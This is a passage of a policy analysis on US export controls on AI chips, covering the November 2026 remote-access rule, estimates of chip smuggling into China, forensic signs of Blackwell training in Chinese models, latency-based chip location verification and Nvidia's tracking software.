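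The share also understates how useful the rented chips are, because they sit in larger clusters than most Chinese-made chips, and training the most advanced models requires large clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide a third of the computing power China can use for such training.

### From the AI Diffusion Rule to the rule of November 2026

The Biden administration had tried a much broader approach with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025 and usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide, with exceptions that depended on the country and the buyer. It also controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most capable unpublished models. Chip companies and allied governments objected, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce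 the rule. It did not introduce a replacement for eighteen months, and the data centres in Johor grew quickly during that time.

BIS released the replacement rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. Its announcement, BIS (2026), says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this unusual wording as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule.

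Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips or servers to any foreign data centre that they know gives certain customers access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The rule covers customers that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 989 × 16, or 15,824. The limit is therefore equivalent to about 758 H100s, which is consistent with the figure of about 750 in The Vanguard USA (2026). About 333 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, at roughly 36,000 TPP each, would reach the same limit.

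An analyst at S&P Global Ratings estimates that this much computing power uses about 1 megawatt of electricity, making the limit low enough to cover most data centres, according to Toyo Keizai's *中国依存"が裏目に出た東南アジアのAIデータセンター*. The AI Diffusion Rule let a company export more than twice that amount without a licence if it counted as a small order. An operator also can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between sites, because BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share work over a network.

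Suppliers must ask the data centre's operator who its customers are and who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the operator cannot or will not answer, BIS treats that as a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before shipping. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the checks extend to a customer's own customers. A Singapore start-up that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company counts as providing access for that company.

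Shipments of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever the chips are for. BIS chose these countries because it sees a higher risk that chips sent there will be diverted. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

The exemptions could matter as much as the limit:

- Buyers in the five countries with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent do not need the new country licence if the supplier reports each month. They still have to obey the limit on serving Chinese customers.
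- Data centres may serve Chinese companies above the limit if the chips do nothing but run commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products, videos and other content. The exporter has to report this use to BIS.
- Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

DayOne gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks this company is ByteDance. The company's main business is recommending videos, and the chips it uses for this could also train a language model, so BIS would have to find out what the chips were running.

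The new control does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. The Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese companies have preferred to rent in other countries because the American government can more easily gather intelligence at home.

### Reaching chips that are already installed

Export controls normally apply when goods move. The November rule extends them by treating a change in a chip's use as a new transfer. If an operator in Johor bought its servers for a Malaysian bank and later rents them to a Chinese developer above the limit, it needs a licence at that point, even though the servers have not moved. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the requirement applies even to an owner who took no part in the original export.

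Chips already serving Chinese customers are harder for the rule to cover, because their use has not changed. Operators that were providing such access before publication have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule has applied to new shipments and new uses since the day of publication, although some press reports, including The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions*, said the whole rule would begin after 90 days. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which existing ban these licences would lift. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds it unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

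An operator that ignores the deadline keeps its servers but may not get the next generation of Nvidia chips, and a data centre that cannot upgrade its chips will lose customers. Washington therefore has more power over a large operator that plans to expand than over a small one that wants to earn what it can from old chips.

The legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over cloud services. The House passed the bill by 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it has not become law. WilmerHale takes BIS's support as a sign that BIS thought it needed the bill. BIS now claims that the October 2023 wording "for an entity" always covered data centres whose main user was a Chinese company, with more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about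 earlier deployments contestable. A court could reject BIS's authority over renting and still uphold its power to refuse new chips to the same data centre, because supplying those chips involves an ordinary export.

### Replies and first effects

Companies began reacting before the rule came out. In early November, Oracle dropped a deal under which Tencent would reportedly have rented 100,000 chips for five years, after American officials raised concerns, according to ChinaTalk. Nvidia told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. That condition alone would let a 100-megawatt site rent nearly half its capacity to Chinese companies, almost 50 times the amount at which the BIS rule now requires a licence.

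On November 24 the United States put Megaspeed and six related entities on its trade blacklist. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade ministry instructed its investment agency to tell operators not to host or serve the blacklisted entities. Malaysia has a lot to lose from a wider quarrel with the United States or China. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, and American and Chinese companies are among its largest investors.

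Lenders reacted within days too. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, relays a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion, for data centres serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, were delayed, under extra review or short of lenders, though none had been cancelled. Banks lend against the rent a data centre is expected to earn over years, so doubt about a Chinese tenant's licence can stop a new building before BIS has refused anything. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, argues that the damage will spread through the region because Chinese companies dominate its rental market.

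The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Analysts quoted by The Straits Times warned that Beijing might retaliate, but ChinaTalk suggests that Xi might not mind the rule much. Beijing was already rationing imported H200s to protect demand for Chinese chips, and a limit on renting also pushes developers toward Chinese chips. DeepSeek plans to train its next large model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950, according to Singh, although its earlier attempt to train on Huawei chips failed.

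It is too early to measure how much computing power China has lost, because existing operators can keep serving it until February. In ChinaTalk's model, every 10 percentage points of rented computing that the rule stops sets back China's computing power for advanced training by a little more than a month as of the end of 2028. A six-month delay, the figure in the article's title, would therefore require the rule to stop somewhat more than half of the rented computing. The American lead in AI models would probably grow by less, because Chinese developers can also learn from the outputs of American models.

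Lenient enforcement could make the effect much smaller than that. BIS expects about a hundred extra licence applications a year and will judge them case by case, so a lenient policy could leave most existing rentals in place. ChinaTalk also doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule strictly, after Trump urged Nvidia's board to bring Huang back. But the department had other ways to limit overseas capacity even before the rule. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would have roughly doubled what China rents. BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

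IFP's October forecast is a fair baseline for judging the rule later because it predates the rule. IFP expected China's rented computing power to grow from the equivalent of about 1 million H100s to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If it stays at 1 million and nothing else changes, China will have about a fifth less AI computing power than IFP forecast. The rule would not account for all of that gap if the AI boom slowed or Nvidia could not make enough chips, and developers could fill part of it by renting in the United States.

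## Tracking AI chips after they are sold

The November 2026 rule on remote access requires suppliers to ask who uses the chips in a foreign data centre. The rule helps only if officials know the chips are there. Governments know most about an AI chip when it is new, because a few companies design these chips, TSMC makes nearly all of them, and exporters need a licence for many destinations. After delivery, officials rely on customs records, occasional inspections and what the owner tells them.

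It is unclear from these sources what happened to all the chips bought by Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that is under investigation for possible diversion to China and denies wrongdoing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes press reports that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia had listed the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. A year later, Jensen Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The other 50,000 or so could be in China, in storage, or at a site missing from Nvidia's list.

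Trade figures give a rougher picture. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it, since two countries often value or classify the same shipment differently. The nonprofit C4ADS (2026) searched public records for individual cases and could trace only $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips along regional trade routes, though it says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

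Large data centres are easier to find than single shipments. Ansari notes that electricity use and infrared images can reveal them, although neither distinguishes AI training from other uses such as climate simulation, and nobody has published the rate of false alarms. Most AI computing power is in large data centres. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself. The chips that officials have lost track of are therefore a small share of the world's total, though they may be a large share of China's.

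### How many chips have been smuggled

In the most detailed estimate, published in April 2026, Epoch AI put the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The 660,000 figure is about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the time and a third of China's. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

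Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. The first starts with chips that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted from legitimate trade, equivalent to about 282,000 H100s. Two cases account for nine-tenths of that total. One is Megaspeed, and in the other, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, though the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China. Epoch AI lowered the total to allow for false claims and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling.

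The estimate depends most on how much smuggling is assumed to go undetected. Suppose chips equal to 150,000 H100s did reach China in the known cases. The true total would be 600,000 if investigators have found a quarter of all smuggling, 1.5 million if they have found a tenth, and under 190,000 if they have found four-fifths. Epoch AI's middle assumption is a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

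The other method starts from the market inside China and multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who do not use dealers. This gives a middle figure of about 700,000 H100 equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first method. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both ranges are so wide that they would probably have overlapped anyway.

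| Estimate | Period | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The table uses Epoch AI's conversions. The earliest estimate comes from CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, which searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, a figure CNAS called patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk based its estimate on CNAS's, and Epoch AI used CNAS's assumptions about sellers, so the three estimates in the table are not independent.

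Chip smuggling has probably grown faster than experts expected. CNAS (2023) forecast that buyers linked to China could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year. Its later estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, although the low end of that estimate's range would still fit the forecast. Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds in 2025, and that their total computing power tripled because about half of them were Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

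These estimates stop at the end of 2025, and smuggling could have risen or fallen since then. The United States began licensing H200 exports to China, and prosecutors broke up several large smuggling operations. Both may have reduced smuggling, but China kept out most of the licensed chips, and Blackwells are still banned.

### Traces of banned chips in Chinese models

In November 2026 a research group called Unemployment Labs claimed that six Chinese AI models showed signs of training on Blackwell chips. The group based its claim on the published weights of models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released openly since April (Mahadik, 2026, *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models*).

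A developer starts training by filling the model with random-looking numbers, which an algorithm generates from a starting value. The software divides this work among the chip's processor cores, so the same starting value produces a different arrangement on a chip with 148 cores, such as Nvidia's B200, than on one with 152, such as the GB200. Some of these numbers hardly change during training, so they are still recognisable in the finished model. The researchers searched for the starting value and number of cores that would reproduce them.

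The match is hard to explain by chance. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) reports that a Blackwell chip reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of numbers from one DeepSeek model, 445 of them exactly, and that an H100 could not reproduce them. The group also tested its method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* (2026).

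Outside checks of the results are still limited. Soha reports that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed them, but the group did not name the researchers, and nobody outside it had repeated all the tests on physical chips. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) reports that the companies had not commented in the sources reviewed for the article.

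Even if the finding is right, it does not establish that anyone smuggled chips or broke the law. The traces identify the chips that generated the starting numbers, which were probably but not certainly the ones that did the training. The traces don't show where those chips were, and Chinese companies could lawfully rent Blackwells in Malaysia when these models were trained. The group estimated, with little confidence, that two of the models each needed thousands of Blackwells for two to three months. If those estimates are roughly right, renting that many chips would now exceed the limit in the November rule.

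### How a chip can prove where it is

Location verification is a check that a chip is where its seller or owner says it is. GPS is a poor way to do this, because its signals do not reliably reach the inside of a data centre and are easy to fake. The method that has attracted most interest measures how quickly a chip can answer a question over the internet. It works in four steps:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip and keeps a matching public key, which can check the chip's signature but not produce it.
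2. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a new random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature, which proves that the right chip answered, and uses the reply time to calculate how far away the chip can be.

No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond (a thousandth of a second). If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km. It could be in the Malaysian state of Johor but not on the coast of Hainan in southern China, which is nearly 2,000 km away. A cautious official would use the speed of light in a vacuum, which is about 50% higher. That raises the maximum distance to 1,500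 km, which still rules out Hainan.

The result is the chip's maximum possible distance from the server. Cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays, so most chips are much nearer than this maximum. A fast reply proves that a chip is near, but a slow reply of 25 milliseconds could come from a chip up to 2,500 km away in southern China or from one in Johor on a busy network. To narrow down the location, officials can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, or test from several servers and find the area that is within range of all of them.

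The servers would not cost much. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, that the system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Nvidia's data-centre business takes in more than $100 billion a quarter. Ansari cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years, based on a few dozen servers.

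### Software updates and new designs

How soon such checks could start depends on whether they need a new chip. According to Transformer, IAPS thinks Nvidia could introduce location verification in as little as six months, while critics point out that major chip redesigns take two to three years. The estimates differ mostly because the first is for adding checks to existing chips and the second is for designing new ones. James Petrie, a computer security expert at the Future of Life Institute, says Nvidia's documents show that its processors already contain the necessary key. Researchers have also demonstrated the method on H100s using ordinary Google cloud servers. For chips like these, the main tasks are writing the software and persuading owners to install it.

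An update that lets chips prove their location would reach only the chips whose owners cooperate. It could help an honest data centre in Malaysia prove that its chips were still there, but it would do nothing about the chips already smuggled into China. Officials would learn of a later diversion mainly because a chip had stopped responding, which also happens when a chip breaks or its owner switches it off.

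A new chip design could make the location check compulsory. Barnett wants chips that work only while they can securely confirm their location, since a check the owner can switch off cannot rule out misuse. Ansari describes a related proposal in which a chip slows to 1% of its normal speed if its licence expires. Another proposal would spread 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would have fewer than 400 million transistors, less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100, so they would take up little space.

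Security is the harder problem because the owner has physical possession of the chip and can work on it for as long as it likes. Nvidia designed its existing protections to keep cloud customers' data separate, not to resist the chip's owner. Ansari thinks ordinary engineering is enough for location checks in software, but that a hardware version that strongly resists tampering still needs research. He does not think the protection has to be perfect. To deter companies, it only has to make cheating cost more than complying. A government with specialised laboratories could probably defeat it on a few chips, but doing so on thousands would be impractical, and inspectors might find the damage later.

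### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing power when a rule takes effect, the rule covers only chips made afterwards, and nobody retires any chips. If the total triples every year, it reaches 300 units after one year and 900 after two. The older chips' share falls to 33% and then 11%, but there are still 100 units of them. If the government had waited one year to introduce the rule, 300 units would have been outside it, and if it had waited two years, 900 would have been.

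Growth is now a little slower than that. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total AI computing power tripled in 2025, and in November 2026 it reported that the total had grown 2.6 times in a year. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, doubling every nine months.

| Time since the rule | Share of older chips if the total triples each year | Share if it grows 2.6 times |
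|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 33% | 38% |
| 2 years | 11% | 15% |
| 3 years | 4% | 6% |

The total grows 2.6-fold a year, so a government that waits two to three years for a new chip design would leave about 7 to 18 times as much computing power outside the rule as if it had acted today. A software rule that started in six months would leave about 1.6 times as much, and owners could then install the software on many of the older chips too.

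Whether the share or the amount matters more depends on the purpose of tracking. If the United States wants to stay ahead of China, the share is a reasonable measure, because a country left with old chips falls further behind each year. If governments want to stop anyone from training a dangerous model in secret, the amount matters more. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given AI capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the low end, 100 units of old chips could do in two years what takes 900 units today.

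The calculation overstates the danger in two ways. Chips wear out, and if owners scrapped a fifth of the old ones each year, only about half would be left after three years. Also, most chips not covered by a tracking rule are in large American data centres, where officials can easily find them. The concern is the much smaller number whose owners nobody can identify.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. The act called for location checks on exported American AI chips within 180 days of becoming law, but did not specify a method. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring location verification.

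Eastland reports that the version congressional leaders agreed to attach to the defence bill in December 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. As of December 4, it was not clear whether this version kept the 180-day deadline.

The option of inventory monitoring could change the act a good deal. A location check shows that a chip is within a certain distance of a server, while an inventory records which chips a data centre has. An inventory is easier to introduce, but it is only as reliable as the person or software doing the counting. The requirement is meant to prevent diversion, and both methods work by making it more likely that an owner who diverts chips is caught and can't buy more. Neither physically stops anyone from moving a chip.

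### Nvidia's own tracking software

Nvidia had not called for such a law, but it began developing tracking software in 2025. Customers install the software, Fleet Intelligence, on their servers, and it reports the chips' condition, identity and location to a cloud service run by Nvidia. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged that it would do little against smuggling at first, because anyone with something to hide could decline to use it.

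Nvidia then made it compulsory for some customers. In November 2026 it reportedly told cloud companies in Southeast Asia that they had to join to become official partners, which get preferred access to its chips. On November 30 it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery. The announcement came just before Congress was to question Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

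The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. If all were B200s, they would equal about 230,000 H100s, or roughly 1% of the 20 million H100 equivalents that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software works on Hopper chips and later generations, but that only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips can be cryptographically verified as genuine. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, how it will check locations during an audit or what happens to a customer who refuses.

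Even so, the requirement could be effective for cloud companies that plan to expand, because Nvidia can refuse to sell them its next chips, much as Washington can under the November rule. The software doesn't identify who is using a chip remotely, so Nvidia has to apply that rule separately.

### Objections to tracking

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and another trade group, TechNet, asked Congress to reconsider the "burdensome" tracking requirements and to study whether they would work before making them law. Cost is the weaker objection, since even the higher estimate of the servers' cost is tiny compared with Nvidia's revenue. Companies would also have to keep records, check customers and deal with chips that stop responding, and the cost of this work is harder to estimate.

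Doubts about feasibility were more reasonable in 2025 than they are now. Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had said tracking was untested and might be impossible. Nvidia now requires it of its own customers, so it can hardly argue that the basic idea does not work. But Fleet Intelligence has mostly run on the servers of willing customers, and nobody has yet tried it or any similar system on many owners who want to evade it.

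Nvidia's main argument has been about security. When Chinese officials questioned the safety of its chips in 2025, the company said the chips contained no hidden access or "kill switches" and argued that such features would be dangerous. Transformer replies that location verification needs neither. The chip only has to sign a number, and the server learns nothing about the data the chip is processing. Fleet Intelligence cannot switch a chip off either, and customers can inspect its code. The objection is much stronger against proposals for chips that slow down or stop without a licence, because anyone who stole the power to issue licences could shut down data centres around the world.

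Chinese suspicion is harder to answer because it does not depend on what the software does. A government that distrusts the United States may assume that a chip that can report its location can report other things too, and China can use that fear to promote Huawei. The risk of losing buyers looks small for now. China already refuses most of the Nvidia chips it could legally buy, and buyers elsewhere have few alternatives while Huawei makes too few chips to supply even China. The risk will grow if Huawei begins exporting in large numbers, particularly to countries that resent having to prove to Washington where their computers are.

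Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment raised a different doubt in 2025, when he told Transformer that location checks make sense only if the American government wants to limit China's access to chips. He thought it might soon stop wanting to. The licensing of the H200 a few months later seemed to prove him right, but by late 2026 Congress was moving the other way. The measures it was considering would still ban Blackwells, and location checks could help enforce that ban.

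### Is the window closing?

Barnett and Ansari both argue that governments have a limited time to act. Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates how reversible each one is. Losing track of existing or newly made chips is "difficult" to reverse, while owners outwitting the monitoring of known chips is "reversible". The ratings differ because governments that know where the chips are can always fall back on cruder methods. As a last resort, they could disconnect the chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm that the power was off. This would need no new technology, but it would be expensive because nobody could use the chips, and it would work only on chips that governments can find.

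Ansari argues that it is practical to register chips or require built-in monitoring because chipmaking is concentrated. Fewer than two dozen plants made chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. He warns that this concentration may not last, particularly since China is spending heavily to end it.

The evidence for Ansari's version is weak so far, since TSMC's share is still rising and Chinese companies supply only a small part of the world's new AI computing power. Chinese chips are a gap in American tracking, because no American law can make Huawei add a location check. But Barnett's plan assumes an agreement in which China would track its own chips, and inspectors could fairly easily watch a few large Chinese factories. A separate Chinese supply chain therefore harms American export controls more than it would harm a joint agreement. The software checks also depend less on factories than on Nvidia,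 which can require them as long as customers need its next chips.

The case that the window for control is closing is stronger for chips already sold. By Epoch AI's figures, the stock of smuggled chips roughly quadrupled in 2025, and no rule passed now will recover those chips. But Barnett admits that nobody knows how many lost chips would be too many, and that there are no clear points of no return. Without such a threshold, "closing" can only mean that control is getting harder and more expensive, not that governments have a set number of years left.

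Uncertainty about how many lost chips it would take for control to fail matters less if their number keeps growing quickly. Suppose the threshold is 1 million untraceable H100 equivalents. Starting from 660,000 at the end of 2025 and growing by a factor of 2.6 each year, the total would pass that mark in about five months. If the threshold were 10 million, it would take a little under three years. A tenfold error about the threshold therefore changes the date by only about two and a half years, roughly the time needed to design a new chip. This supports Barnett's advice to act before the danger is certain.

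The growth rate is the weakest assumption here. Smuggling need not grow as fast as sales, and two cases account for most of the known total, so a few successful prosecutions could slow it a lot. If the stock of lost chips grew by only 20% a year, it would take 15 years to reach 10 million, giving governments plenty of time to learn more.

How much to do now also depends on how burdensome each step is. Software location checks are cheap and would be useful for export controls even if nobody ever needed to restrain AI. Barnett also suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and having them rent from large cloud companies instead. This would burden universities and small firms much more. It would keep the chips in a few places that officials can find, but, as in Johor, officials would still have to work out who was using the chips.
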